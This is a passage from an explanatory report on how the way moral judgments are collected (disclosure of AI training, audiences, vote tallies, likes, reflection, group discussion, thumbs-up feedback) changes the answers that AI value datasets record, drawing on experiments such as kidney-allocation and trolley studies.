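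A direct test needs three groups facing the same moral question. The first would hear nothing about AI, the second would hear that an AI will learn from each person's answer alone, and the third would hear that each answer is one of a million the AI will learn from. Comparing the first and third groups would show whether people answer more fairly when they know they are part of a large crowd training an AI. Neither Treiman nor Klockmann made that comparison.

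### Describing something or judging it

People can also know that they are labelling data without knowing what their labels will decide. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) examines how this affects labels for four invented rulebooks: a dress code, a school meal policy, a pet policy for an apartment building and guidelines for online comments. Each rulebook banned three features. Among other things, the pet policy banned large dogs.

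For each rulebook, the researchers collected labels for 2,000 pictures or comments. Twenty online workers described each item without seeing the rule, by saying whether it had each of the three features. The researchers counted the item as a violation if a worker said yes to any feature. Another 20 workers read the rule, judged whether the item broke it, and then gave their reasons.

The descriptions produced more violations than the judgments for all four rulebooks, although the two methods should logically produce the same verdicts. The gap was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, but between 15 and 20 for meals and pets. It was most noticeable in borderline cases, such as a skirt that some people would call short and others wouldn't. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that workers who were judging gave the benefit of the doubt because a wrong verdict could harm someone,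 while a wrong description is only inaccurate.

Part of the gap might arise because a worker who answers three questions has three chances to say yes. If each doubtful feature gets a yes 10% of the time, independently of the others, then about 27% of workers will report at least one. But this doesn't seem to be the main cause. When the researchers had some of the workers who knew the rule assess the features before giving a verdict instead of after, the verdicts did not change significantly.

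Missing context doesn't fully explain the difference either. Another group described the items after learning, for example, that the clothes were for an office or school. Their labels still differed from those of the people who judged violations, so knowing that your answer is a verdict apparently has an effect beyond that of knowing the setting.

The researchers trained image and text classifiers on each kind of label and tested them against people's direct judgments of new items. The classifiers trained on descriptions were less accurate and more often found violations where people saw none. Switching from judgments to descriptions reduced accuracy about as much as corrupting 20 to 40% of the training labels or discarding at least half of the data. For comments, training the small model on judgments instead of descriptions raised its accuracy by about 5.5%, while using a larger model trained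 on descriptions raised accuracy by only about 2.1%.

Because of this, Balagopalan and colleagues want developers to publish the exact questions they asked labellers, and to warn users when a model that makes judgments has learned from descriptions. They didn't tell their workers that an AI would learn from their answers, so their study tests a different kind of disclosure from Treiman's. It shows that people's answers depend on what they think the answers will decide, even when there is no money involved and no AI to train.

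### When an app doesn't say what the answers are for

If players aren't told how their answers will be used, they have to guess. One may think a trolley cartoon is a personality quiz, while another thinks the answers will be used to program a car. Similarly, a user may tap thumbs-up to thank a chatbot without meaning to train it. The dataset then mixes answers to different questions, with no record of which question each person thought they were answering.

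The share of players who know they are training an AI can also change over time. Suppose that 30% of players would choose an option if they thought the app was only a quiz, and 50% would choose it if they thought they were training an AI. If one player in ten knows about the training, 32% of all players choose the option. If news coverage later raises that share to nine in ten, the figure rises to 48%. A developer could easily mistake this rise for a change in public morals, when it came from more players knowing what the app was for.

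Telling people that their answers will train an AI would make the answers easier to interpret, but it wouldn't make them neutral. Treiman and colleagues treat the shift among their trainers as a bias, because developers often assume that training data show how people normally behave. This concern is reasonable for a system that has to predict which offers people will accept. But if a system is meant to treat people fairly, the trainers' answers may be better, since these people knew they were setting an example.

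None of these studies tested a playful app. The researchers paid people to split money or label items, and nobody took part for fun or had a result to share with friends. A real case suggests that telling volunteers they are training an AI could have very different effects. In 2016, as Treiman and colleagues recount, Microsoft put a chatbot called Tay on Twitter to learn from its conversations with users. Some users deliberately taught it to be racist and antisemitic, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours. These users knew that they were training an AI, and some may have done it because they found that fun.

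## Does an audience or a share button change the moral answer?

A moral quiz app made for fun may show people how others voted, give them points or likes, and let them share their results with friends. People who expect others to see an answer may pick one that makes them look good (reputation). Those who see how others voted may move towards the majority (conformity), and those who get likes or points for an answer may give more answers of the same sort (social reward). Researchers have studied all three mechanisms, but mostly outside quizzes, so their results are only indirect evidence about share buttons.

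### What others infer from an answer

Reputation can only matter if people judge each other by their answers to moral dilemmas. Everett, Pizarro and Crockett (2016), in *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, tested this with the footbridge case. In one experiment, 144 American online workers each read that a stranger had supported or opposed pushing the large man, and why. They then played a trust game with real money, in which each participant received a small sum and chose how much to send to the stranger. The experimenter multiplied that amount, and the stranger could return some of it or keep it all. Participants sent 59% of their money to strangers who had opposed pushing and 40% to strangers who had supported it.

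Participants may just have trusted people who agreed with them, since most (72%) opposed pushing. Those who supported pushing did not send significantly more money to fellow supporters than to opponents, but there were only about 40 of them, too few to rule out a moderate preference. In an earlier version with imaginary money, though, supporters expected opponents to return more than fellow supporters would.

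Part of the distrust may come from the violence of pushing someone. With imaginary money, the gap in the amounts sent was 23 percentage points when the man would be pushed, but 11 points when a switch would drop him through a trapdoor. Participants also thought better of strangers who supported the sacrifice but had found the decision very difficult, although they didn't send them significantly more money. A shared quiz result usually shows the choice but not how hard it was, so it may make a utilitarian player look colder than they are.

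Bostyn and Roets later replicated the main finding, according to FORRT's *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, an entry in an online atlas of replications. The finding has exceptions, as the title of *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians* (2023) indicates. Still, someone who shares a footbridge answer with strangers has some reason to oppose pushing, whatever they think in private.

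### Adjusting the answer to the audience

Rom and Conway (2018), in *The strategic moral self*, found that people correctly predicted that others would see them as warmer if they rejected harm and as more competent if they accepted it for the greater good. An audience that values competence should therefore push answers toward accepting harm, while one that values warmth should push them toward rejecting it.

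One of their seven studies tested this with 200 American online workers, who imagined being interviewed for a scholarship they badly wanted. Rom (2017), in *Impression Formation and Impression Management*, notes that the idea came from a real fellowship application that included a moral dilemma. Half the participants read that the foundation wanted someone "good-natured, helpful, and a good listener", and the rest read that it wanted someone skilled, ambitious and "a good thinker". Everyone then read a dilemma about a vaccine and rated how appropriate it was to cause harm for a better outcome, from 1 (not appropriate) to 7 (appropriate). They gave the answer they thought the interviewers expected, the one they would give privately and the one they would give in the interview.

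| Average rating | Foundation wants warmth | Foundation wants competence |
|---|---|---|
| Answer the interviewers expect | 4.60 | 5.64 |
| Private answer | 5.28 | 5.16 |
| Answer in the interview | 4.37 | 5.40 |

The private answers were about the same in both groups, while the interview answers differed by about one point. This counts against the idea that the word "helpful" simply made people think more about harm, since that should have changed their private answers too. Most of the adjustment came from people facing the foundation that wanted warmth, whose interview answers were 0.9 points below their private ones. The other group's interview answers were 0.2 points above their private ones.

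The study probably exaggerates how much people adjust their answers. Participants gave all three answers one after another, so they could easily guess that the researchers were interested in the differences. The interview was also imaginary, and a prestigious scholarship is a stronger reason to please an audience than a few friends' opinion of a quiz result. Rom and Conway showed that people know how to adjust their answers, and in which direction, but not whether they would bother to do so in an app.

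### Being watched for real

In *Social observation increases deontological judgments in moral dilemmas*, Lee, Sul and Kim (2018) randomly assigned 48 Korean students to two equal groups and led one group to believe they were being watched. They told these students that two experimenters would monitor and write down their answers in case a technical fault lost the data, and showed them the room with the second screen. They told the other group that the computer would encrypt their answers and keep them anonymous. Nobody actually watched either group.

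In dilemmas involving direct bodily harm, students who thought they were being watched chose the deontological option 64% of the time, compared with 52% for the others. They also took longer to answer and felt less confident. Each group had only 24 students, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 21 percentage points.

A larger replication by Szumowska and colleagues (2026) found no sign that observation affected some types of dilemma more than others (p = .768), according to FORRT's *Social observation increases deontological judgments in moral dilemmas*. Judging from the published statistics, it had about 156 participants, three times as many as the original. The replication was part of a large project, described by Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioral sciences*, that repeated findings from 164 papers. Only about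 half of them replicated.

Tyner and colleagues caution that a failed replication doesn't prove the original finding wrong. Culture could explain the different results. Lee and colleagues cite evidence that Koreans see the deontological answer as the typically moral one, and people elsewhere may be less sure what an observer wants to hear. But support for the common claim that people reject sacrifice more often when others are watching is weak, because the original study was small, with a wide margin of error, and a larger one later found no effect.

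A virtual observer doesn't seem to change people's answers either. In *You can't judge me!*, Sterna, Pilarczyk and colleagues (2024) gave 62 people most of the same dilemmas in a virtual reality headset, both alone and in front of a realistic virtual person who made eye contact. The virtual person had no detectable effect on their choices. Sterna and colleagues present this as a limit on the influence of virtual characters, but given the failed replication, a simpler reading is that human observers might not have changed the answers either.

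### Does an audience strengthen a loaded label?

An audience might also make people more sensitive to wording. If one button says "fair", choosing the other looks bad, and should look worse when someone is watching. *Does observability amplify sensitivity to moral frames?* (Capraro, Jordan and Tappin, 2020) tested this with 3,610 online workers across two experiments.

Each participant chose between two ways of paying themselves and two other people. In the first experiment, they could give everyone 13 cents, or give one of the other two people 23 cents and everyone else 13. The second experiment used smaller sums. Some participants saw neutral labels, while others saw the equal split described as "fair". Afterwards, everyone played a trust game in which a new partner decided how much money to send them. Half the participants knew that this partner would first learn which split they had chosen,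 so they had a financial reason to look trustworthy.

The label clearly raised the share of participants choosing the equal split. In the researchers' model, the share rose from about 45% to 59% when the choice was private, and from about 42% to 61% when the partner would see it. The effect was thus about five percentage points larger in public, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = .145). The experiments could reliably detect only differences of nine points or more, so they could have missed a real five-point difference. Among participants in the second experiment who answered every comprehension question correctly, the label's effect was significantly larger in public, but this result was exploratory.

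In the same data, being seen had little effect on its own. The share choosing the equal split differed by only two or three percentage points between private and public choices, whichever labels people saw. This is the largest experiment on reputation discussed so far, and its participants had real money to gain from a good impression. However, a choice about a few cents may reveal less about someone than a choice about killing.

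The label's effect in private is the more important result for anyone designing a moral app. Capraro and colleagues suggest that people may have absorbed the wish to do the right thing so thoroughly that they don't need an audience. Alternatively, they may behave out of habit as if someone might be watching. Either way, making answers anonymous wouldn't remove the influence of a word like "fair" on a button.

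### Seeing how others voted

People can conform to a majority without an audience. Bostyn and Roets (2017), in *An Asymmetric Moral Conformity Effect*, showed people trolley-type dilemmas with invented figures indicating that most earlier participants had chosen either the utilitarian or the deontological option. A comparison group saw no figures. In two studies, people conformed to deontological majorities but not to utilitarian ones.

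Reputation could explain the asymmetry. If people trust deontologists more, joining a deontological majority is safe, but joining a utilitarian one may still make a person look cold. Bostyn and Roets interpreted the effect as people strategically shifting their answers. But Hennig and Rebholz, in *Applying the Advice Taking Paradigm to Moral Cognition Research*, point out that Bostyn and Roets recorded only the answers people gave after seeing the figures, so nobody knows who changed their mind.

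The size of the shift depends on people's initial answers, because a majority can only win over those who disagree with it. Suppose 70% of people would choose the utilitarian option without seeing others' answers, and one in five of those who disagree with a majority switch to its view. A utilitarian majority would then move 6% of people and a deontological majority 14%, although both are equally persuasive. A small study could easily detect the larger shift and miss the smaller one. The direction of the asymmetry is also uncertain, since later experiments in Russia found more conformity to utilitarian majorities.

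Marton-Alper, Sobeh and Shamay-Tsoory, in *The effects of individual moral inclinations on group moral conformity*, did record people's starting points. Their participants rated decisions in trolley-like dilemmas alone and then again after seeing other people's ratings. In a test with 363 people, they tended to move towards the group. This happened online, without any discussion, so a display of other people's votes may be enough to change answers. (Groups that exchange arguments are a different matter, because members may learn something besides what is popular.)

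Conformity also makes a large number of votes less informative than it looks. In a hypothetical app that shows the current tally next to each question, suppose one player in ten copies the majority and the rest split evenly between options A and B. A's share will settle at about 55% if A happens to take an early lead, and at about 45% if B does. Two copies of the app with identical players could therefore end up ten points apart, and another million votes would only make each wrong result look more certain.

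### Likes, points and what people aim for

Likes can change what people post even if they never learn what the majority thinks. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady and colleagues (2021) analyzed 12.7 million tweets from 7,331 Twitter users. Users were more likely to express outrage later when their outraged tweets received more likes and shares than usual. The effect was small. Doubling the feedback was associated with about 2 to 3% more outrage on the next day of tweeting.

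Tweets alone can't show that likes caused the outrage, because a scandal could increase both. So Brady and colleagues also ran two experiments in which a total of 240 people chose what to post in a simulated network. Positive feedback made them more likely to post outrage there too.

The researchers also found that users matched the amount of outrage that was normal in their network. In politically extreme networks, where outrage was common, users responded less to likes. This makes sense if people use likes partly to learn what their group approves of, because those who already know have less to learn. A collector therefore should not assume that the effects of likes and visible votes simply add up.

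A user may learn to post angrier messages without coming to think that anything is more wrong, just as people in the imaginary interview changed their public answers but kept their private ones. Unchanged private views would do little to protect a value dataset, because it stores only what people expressed.

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues in *How Twitter Gamifies Communication* (2021) that scoring speech can change what speakers are trying to do. People talk for many reasons, including to inform, console or understand each other. Twitter scores every remark by likes, retweets and followers, which mostly measure whether it quickly pleased a lot of people. A clear score is more fun to pursue than a vague goal like mutual understanding, so users may start aiming for the score instead. Nguyen thinks this narrowing of goals is fine in ordinary games, where players adopt a goal only temporarily,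 but public conversation has purposes beyond the platform and suffers when people stop pursuing them.

Applied to a moral quiz, Nguyen's argument is that players who start out trying to judge what is right may end up choosing whatever scores well. Likes could cause this, and so could a message such as "You agreed with 83% of players", which turns agreement into a score. Nguyen gives no measurements, and the argument doesn't imply that everyone will chase the score. In the experiment with the morality meter, for instance, players mostly ignored the meter when the right choice was obvious. A quiz that shows a single score at the end also gives players little chance to learn which answers raise the score, unless they play again.

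### Before, between and after the answers

When a feature appears determines which answers it can affect.

| What the player sees | Earliest answer it can change | Likely mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| A friend's shared result, before playing | The first | Conformity |
| An offer to share the result, announced at the start | The first | Reputation |
| A tally next to each question | The first | Conformity |
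| A tally after each answer | The second | Conformity |
| Likes or points after each answer | The second | Social reward |
| An unannounced results page after the last question | None in that session | None |

Showing players how others voted after each answer can influence their next answer, which a results page at the end, such as the Moral Machine's, cannot do. The effect is probably smaller than the conformity experiments suggest. Participants in those experiments saw other people's views on the dilemma they were judging, whereas a player who sees the vote on the previous dilemma has to guess what the same crowd would think about the next one.

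Expecting a results page may still affect players' answers by leading them to think about other people's opinions. *Effect of being conscious of others on moral condemnation* (2017) compared people who only rated how unacceptable various behaviours were with people who first estimated how others would rate them. Among those who estimated others' ratings first, younger people tended to be less condemning and older people more condemning. These shifts could cancel out in a dataset's overall average, and a game with mostly young players would show only the shift towards less condemnation.

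A share button also differs from an observer in the room because players usually see their result before deciding whether to post it. They may answer more honestly because they can keep an embarrassing result private, but someone who wants a result worth posting may choose the funniest or most shocking answers. If players mostly share flattering results, a friend who follows the link has seen a skewed sample of answers before the first question.

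Nobody appears to have randomly assigned people to take the same moral survey with or without a share button. The most relevant evidence suggests that an audience has a small average effect when players don't know what it wants, as in the experiments on splitting money. The effect could be larger when the audience's wishes are obvious, as in the scholarship interview, and its direction would then depend on who the player's friends are.

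## Do people answer differently after reflection, and should those answers count for more?

People can change their answers even when the format, stakes and audience stay the same. Someone deciding which of two patients should get a kidney may choose one on Monday and the other on Thursday, and a researcher who asked only once would miss the change. Researchers have to measure this ordinary variation first because it can easily be mistaken for an effect of reflection.

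### The same two patients, ten times over

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tracked people's answers over two weeks. Online workers took part in up to ten sessions. In each session, they saw 60 pairs of imaginary patients and chose which patient in each pair should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as the years of life they would gain, their time on the waiting list and the number of people who depended on them. Six pairs appeared in every session. The software shuffled the order of the features and swapped the patients' positions to make repeated pairs harder to recognise.

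On pairs where nearly everyone favoured the same patient, people also answered consistently at least 99% of the time. But the larger of the two studies, with 52 people, included three controversial pairs, and people gave their own most common answer to those only 86 to 88% of the time. Just five of the 52 never changed an answer.

Even these figures overstate how consistent people are, because the measure compares each answer with the one that person gave most often. Someone who picks patient A 17 times and patient B three times scores 85%. Given how much the participants differed from each other, two random answers from the same person would disagree about one time in five.

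Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main reason people changed their answers. They spent longer on answers that departed from their usual choice (13.7 seconds against 9.1 for one pair), and when asked to confirm a choice, they went back less than 2% of the time. People wavered more when the decision was close. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each person gave to each feature and used the weights to score both patients. The gap between the two scores had a correlation of 0.43 with the stability of the person's answers.

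That correlation is partly circular, because the researchers estimated the weights from all of a person's answers, including the wavering ones. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, avoided this by estimating the weights only from pairs that people saw once. People still wavered more on difficult pairs. The 404 participants completed three to five sessions and departed from their usual answer 6 to 20% of the time, depending on the pair.

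Wavering also makes people harder to model. Boerstler and colleagues trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Two models of the same person agreed about 80% of the time, and models of two different people agreed about 73% of the time. Even models of a simulated person who followed fixed rules agreed only 89% of the time, so perfect agreement wasn't achievable. The same-person models were also at a slight disadvantage, because each learned from one session, while the models used to compare different people learned from all of each person's sessions. Still, a model trained on one session seems to capture much of what people have in common and surprisingly little of what distinguishes one person from another.

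People waver similarly on trolley problems. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, gave 288 people the same six sacrificial dilemmas twice, about a week apart. On average, 14% of judgments switched from approving the sacrifice to rejecting it, or the reverse. More than half of the participants switched on at least one dilemma.

Some people who reversed a judgment might have thought it over during the week and changed their minds for good reasons. To check, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong presented the same dilemmas a third time. Reasoned changes should last, but people who had reversed a judgment once were more likely to reverse one again. About 16% of participants said that thinking or talking about the dilemmas had changed their mind, and they accounted for only about a fifth of the reversals. However, the question covered only thinking done outside the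 study, so it missed anyone who reconsidered while rereading a dilemma. The repeated reversals are better evidence that most of the changes weren't reasoned.

Given these results, any experiment on reflection needs a comparison group that answers twice with no reflection in between. Some people will give a different answer the second time whether or not they reflect.

### What twenty people said they were weighing

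Most models of moral choice assume that people add up points. In the kidney studies, the researchers extended the Bradley–Terry formula by building each patient's score from their features:

$$\ln \frac{P(\text{choose A})}{P(\text{choose B})} = \sum_F \beta_F\,(A_F - B_F)$$

Here $A_F$ and $B_F$ are the two patients' values for a feature, such as the number of dependents, and $\beta_F$ is the weight the person gives that feature. Each feature has a single weight, and only the difference between the two patients' values counts.

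Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 people in the US about such choices and found that many didn't reason this way. In the formula, a second child adds as much to a patient's score as the first. But one interviewee said the suffering was "enormous in both situations" and counted only whether a patient had any dependents. Others ignored small differences, or considered waiting time only once it reached around five years, because they had learned that people on dialysis live five to ten years on average. Half of the interviewees used some threshold or transformation of this kind.

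The weight of a feature could also depend on the other features. Two people thought dependents mattered only if they were young. Another gave waiting time more weight in one pair of patients than in the previous pair, because the patients in the later pair were more alike on everything else. Under a model with fixed weights, this might look inconsistent, although the person was following a sensible rule.

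People can also make the same choice for different reasons. Some interviewees counted heavy drinking against a patient because it might damage the new kidney, while others thought patients should answer for their past behaviour. In a simple choice between two patients, both groups would pass over the heavy drinker. But they might disagree about a patient who gave up alcohol ten years ago, and a dataset of simple choices would not predict that disagreement.

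Four of the 20 changed their opinion as they explained it. One had said that a patient's future working hours shouldn't matter, then began to treat them as a sign of the patient's quality of life after the transplant. This looks more like reflection than anything in the repeated surveys, because the person gave a reason for the change. But asking people for reasons is also a format. They may settle on whatever is easiest to put into words, and the reasons they give may not be what produced their choice.

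### Two minutes to think

Paxton, Ungar and Greene published two experiments in 2012 that seemed to show reflection changing moral judgments. In one, people made more utilitarian judgments if they had first worked on puzzles in which the obvious answer is wrong. In the other, people read about consensual sex between adult siblings and either a strong or a weak argument that it was morally acceptable. The strong argument was more persuasive than the weak one, but only among people who had extra time to think.

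Neither result has replicated well. FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* lists two failed replications. In one, the puzzles did not make people's judgments more utilitarian. *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2022) describes two further attempts at the sibling experiment, with 347 and 717 Czech students who had either two minutes to consider the argument or no time. In the first, neither the time nor the quality of the argument made a difference. In the second, the stronger argument had a very small effect, which was no larger for students who had time to think.

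Many other experiments have tried to prevent or encourage reflection. Some set a time limit or made people memorise a string of characters while they judged, and others imposed a delay or told people to think carefully. *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction* (Rehren, 2024) combined 68 such studies of sacrificial dilemmas, with about 14,000 participants. On average, more reflection went with slightly more utilitarian judgments, but the difference was 0.06 standard deviations and not quite statistically significant (p = .057). If half of people would otherwise approve of a sacrifice, a shift of that size would raise the share to about 52%.

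The true average may be even smaller. Small studies with results in the other direction were suspiciously rare, which suggests that some went unpublished. When Rehren corrected for this, one method estimated the effect at about zero and another at slightly below zero.

Haste is part of a playful format, and these studies are the best evidence about its effects. They suggest that rushing people through trolley problems doesn't reliably push them towards either option. But an average near zero can hide opposite effects in different studies, and the results varied much more than chance would explain. Haste could also make answers noisier without favouring either option. Rehren notes that time pressure may often just stop people from understanding the question. People who haven't understood it are likely to answer differently next time.

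What people think about may matter more than how long they think. In *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*, participants who considered the reasons for their choices gave more weight to moral norms. Kara-Yakoubian (2025) reports in *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* that this did not affect how much weight they gave to consequences or whether they preferred to act. The result goes against the dual-process theory, which predicts that reflection makes people more utilitarian. One possible explanation is that "you shouldn't kill people" comes to mind at once and is easy to defend, whereas a calculation of lives saved is open to objections. If so, an app that asks "why?" after each dilemma may get different answers from one that only makes players wait, and neither set would be the only one people could reach by reflecting.

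### Talking it over

In a discussion, other people bring arguments and facts that a person wouldn't have thought of alone, but they also bring social pressure. Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami separated the two by having people judge dilemmas three times, first in private, then in a group of four or five that had to agree on an answer, and finally in private again. The dilemmas included real-life and trolley-type cases, and in each, participants judged whether it was acceptable to break a moral rule for the benefit of the greatest number.

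In a study covered by Marginal Revolution's *Many heads are more utilitarian than one* (2021), groups gave more utilitarian answers than their members gave privately before or after the discussion. The paper's highlights, quoted there, call this "normative conformity", meaning that people consented to a group answer they didn't personally accept. If arguments had persuaded them, their final private answers should have stayed closer to the group's.

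Conformity explains why people went along with the group, but not why the groups moved in a utilitarian direction. The researchers found that people were less stressed after judging in groups than alone. It may be easier to approve of a sacrifice when nobody is solely responsible for it. Similarly, the students in the experiment by Klockmann and colleagues were more selfish when other people's choices also trained the algorithm.

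Two later studies have conflicting findings on how groups judge moral dilemmas. In *Moral-dilemma judgments by individuals and groups*, groups were more sensitive than individuals to consequences, such as how much good a sacrifice would do, but they cared just as much about norms and were just as reluctant to act.

*Compromising on Moral Issues* used the same sequence of private, group and private judgments, but asked whether each option in a dilemma was acceptable and whether it was required. It found evidence against a utilitarian shift and suggests that groups settle on the minimum that all their members can accept. Suppose one member thinks the doctor must sacrifice the patient and another thinks the doctor must not. They can't agree on what is required, but they can agree that either choice is acceptable. This could explain part of the earlier result, because Keshmirian and colleagues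 asked only whether the utilitarian decision was acceptable. A group that had become more tolerant of both options would therefore have looked more utilitarian.

In 2019, Joaquin Navajas and colleagues published two studies of discussion outside the laboratory. Live audiences in two countries, more than 3,000 people in one study and nearly 600 in the other, rated how acceptable a controversial action was in several moral scenarios. They then formed groups of three and tried to agree on a rating. Groups often reached agreement when the members with extreme views were unsure of them and a member with a moderate view was confident. These confident moderates had the most influence on the group's rating.

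This suggests that discussion doesn't always drive people to extremes, but it doesn't show that the best argument wins, since a moderate can be confident and wrong. A trio's agreed rating may reflect who was most confident as much as what the three people value. A collector who stores only that rating also loses the disagreement that came before it.

### Asking the public to write the rules

Some AI developers have asked the public for general principles instead of verdicts on particular cases. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, ran Collective Constitutional AI, in which about 1,000 Americans helped draft a "constitution", a list of written principles for training a chatbot. They used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and can add their own. They contributed more than 1,100 statements and cast about 38,000 votes. The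 organisers turned the statements with broad support into principles, and Anthropic trained a model on them.

Polis lets participants agree or disagree with strangers' statements but not reply to them, though projects like this are often described as deliberative. The main difference from a moral game was that participants could propose their own statements instead of choosing between two options written by someone else. The exercise didn't measure people's views before and after taking part, so it can't show whether reading the statements changed anyone's mind.

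STELA, a project led by researchers at Google DeepMind, involved more discussion. In focus groups, members of four communities in the United States talked about examples of chatbot behaviour and developed rules for it. They gave reasons as well as rules, which helps when a rule has to cover a case that nobody discussed. Both exercises show that developers can obtain principles from the public. But STELA wasn't a before-and-after experiment either, so neither exercise shows how those principles differ from what the same people would have said in a two-minute survey.

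Vote totals for principles may also overstate how much people agree, a weakness that specific cases don't have. Nearly everyone can support "the AI should be fair" while disagreeing about which patient should get the kidney. In the interviews about kidneys, some people cited fairness as a reason to favour whoever had waited longest, and others cited it as a reason to ignore a patient's children.

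### Which answer is the person's own?

Someone might give one answer in a game, another after an hour's discussion, and a third when real money is at stake. Philosophers have long argued about which kind of judgment deserves the most trust, and the best-known proposal comes from John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he gave special standing to considered judgments, which people make in conditions that favour good judgment. He set aside judgments that people make hesitantly, when they are upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from one of the answers.

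Considered judgments are the starting point of the method of reflective equilibrium. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong explain that a person using this method compares their judgments about particular cases with general principles, and revises either until they fit together. Someone might believe that a hospital should never consider a patient's lifestyle, then notice that they would still refuse a kidney to a patient who intends to keep drinking. They would have to give up one of these views or find a distinction that reconciles them. The method needs stable judgments. Two opposite judgments about the same act can't both be right, and if a person gives one this week and the other next week for no reason, it is hard to say which should count.

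On the Rawlsian view, a judgment is considered if people understood the case, looked for reasons on both sides and compared their verdict with their other beliefs. Extra time doesn't ensure this. The students who had two minutes to think about an argument for incest may have spent them thinking about something else. Hardly any of the experiments on reflection required this much of people, so their weak results are not strong evidence against the Rawlsian view, though they are evidence against the simpler idea that a collector can get considered answers just by adding a delay.

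A collector who followed Rawls's conditions and discarded every hesitant answer would lose many of the answers about the controversial kidney patients, where people took longest and wavered most. Yet Boerstler and colleagues point out that difficult cases reveal the most about where a person draws the line. Rawls's solution is to work out principles from the firm judgments and apply them to the doubtful ones. The people whose values are being collected should do this themselves, but few datasets ask them to.

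Some critics object that people often reflect in groups, which leads to persuasion and conformity. The group experiments partly support this objection, because people agreed to answers that they gave up once they were alone. The same result suggests a remedy for conformity, which is to let people talk and then ask each of them privately. Persuasion is harder to judge. If someone changes their answer after hearing a good argument, reflection has worked as intended, and it would be odd to prefer their earlier, less informed view. The worry is justified when people are swayed by something other than the argument, such as the speaker's confidence or status, and asking them privately afterwards would not remove that influence.

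Another group of critics trusts behaviour more than talk, because anyone can claim to care about strangers when they have nothing to lose. There is some support for this, since the people who imagined paying to spare a stranger electric shocks were far more generous than the people who had real banknotes in front of them. But the selfish choice didn't necessarily reveal truer values. Those who kept the money stood to gain from doing so, which is one of the conditions under which Rawls would discount a judgment. Keswani and colleagues, in their paper on active learning, similarly distinguish moral preferences, which are meant to be impartial, from preferences about what is best for oneself, and a choice with real money at stake mixes the two.

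The students who decided which mice would get a shock, however, had nothing to gain, so their choices can't be discounted as selfish. A strict Rawlsian could still object that they were uncomfortable and had only 20 seconds. But they could see the animals, and people who only read about a harm may not fully grasp it. Real situations may therefore improve a judgment by making it better informed, while fear, hurry or temptation makes it worse. Whether a real choice deserves more weight than a survey answer depends on which effect was stronger.

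A more radical view is that people often have no preference until they are asked. According to research that Keswani and colleagues cite in *Moral Change or Noise?*, people form many of their preferences while choosing. Someone who has never thought about how to weigh having two children against spending five years on a waiting list has to invent a policy on the spot, and a different format may lead them to invent a different one. On this view, it makes little sense to ask whether a game distorts a person's "real" preference about such a case.

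The kidney studies suggest that people construct some moral preferences when asked, but not others. People almost never changed their answers on the easy pairs, even though the positions and the order of features varied, so they weren't making up a new policy each time. Construction fits the close calls much better, but indifference could also explain them. A person who thinks two patients have equally good claims may choose one today and the other tomorrow without any change in their values.

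Many of Keswani and colleagues' participants relied on fewer features in later sessions. They may have grown tired of comparing eight features for each patient, which would make their early answers better, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, which would favor the later ones. The recorded choices would look the same either way, so the researchers conclude that anyone collecting moral judgments also needs to ask people for their reasons.

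If people construct their preferences when asked, the conditions of the question matter more, because they help determine what the person ends up believing. A preference that someone formed after hearing the relevant facts and objections should count for more in a serious decision than one they formed while playing an animated game. But whoever collects the answers then shares responsibility for the result, and can't defend it by saying that the public already thought so.

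### It depends on what the data is for

Suppose a hospital wants an AI to forecast which patients its doctors will choose for kidneys, so that it can plan operations. It should collect whatever best predicts those choices, including the doctors' haste and biases. A doctor's considered view helps only to the extent that the doctor acts on it. The system also has to predict wavering. If a doctor would choose patient A on 85% of days, the accurate forecast is an 85% chance of A, and replacing it with a firm "A" reached after an hour of discussion would make the forecast worse.

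The hospital might instead want to know what the public thinks before it changes its policy. Then it matters most that the people who answer resemble the public and that the question offers the options they would want, including treating two patients as equal. If a few hundred people spend a weekend discussing transplants, their conclusions are closer to an estimate of what the public would think with the same information and discussions. They don't measure current opinion, because the public at large hasn't had those discussions. Both kinds of answer can be useful to a policymaker, but a hospital that reported the group's conclusions as current opinion could be surprised by the reaction to its policy.

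Finally, the hospital might want a system that advises a transplant committee. Considered judgments have their strongest claim here, because people ask for advice in order to do better than their first reaction. A system trained on a committee member's quick choices would repeat that person's momentary leanings back to them as if they were authoritative advice. One interviewee in Keswani and colleagues' study worried that AI systems "don't have my thought process", and most of the 20 wanted strong human oversight of any AI used for such decisions. For advice, people's reasons are at least as valuable as their verdicts. A system given the reasons of the interviewee who changed their mind about working hours could ask whether a patient who can't work might still have a good life after the transplant, whereas one given only that interviewee's choice of patient would just favour people with longer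 working weeks.

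## What do thumbs-up buttons and quick votes reveal about values?

A chatbot company may use a thumbs-up on a reply to train its next model, even though nobody asked the user a question. The people who chose between kidney patients at least knew what question they were answering.

Suppose a user describes a quarrel with their sister, and the chatbot replies that they were right to stay away from her wedding. The user taps thumbs-up, perhaps because they agree with the verdict, or because they liked the warm tone, a joke or being told they had done nothing wrong. A thumbs-down is equally unclear, since the user may be objecting to a factual error, a lecture or an unwelcome truth.

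A thumbs-up or quick vote records satisfaction with a reply. It reveals something about the user's values only indirectly, when the reply contains moral advice and the user is reacting to that advice.

### From a tap to a training signal

Researchers at Meta have described the process in detail. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used the heart emoji, or "love" reaction, that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a reply. They worked in three steps:

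1. They took a million conversations and labelled the chatbot's last reply 1 if the user had given it a heart and 0 if not.
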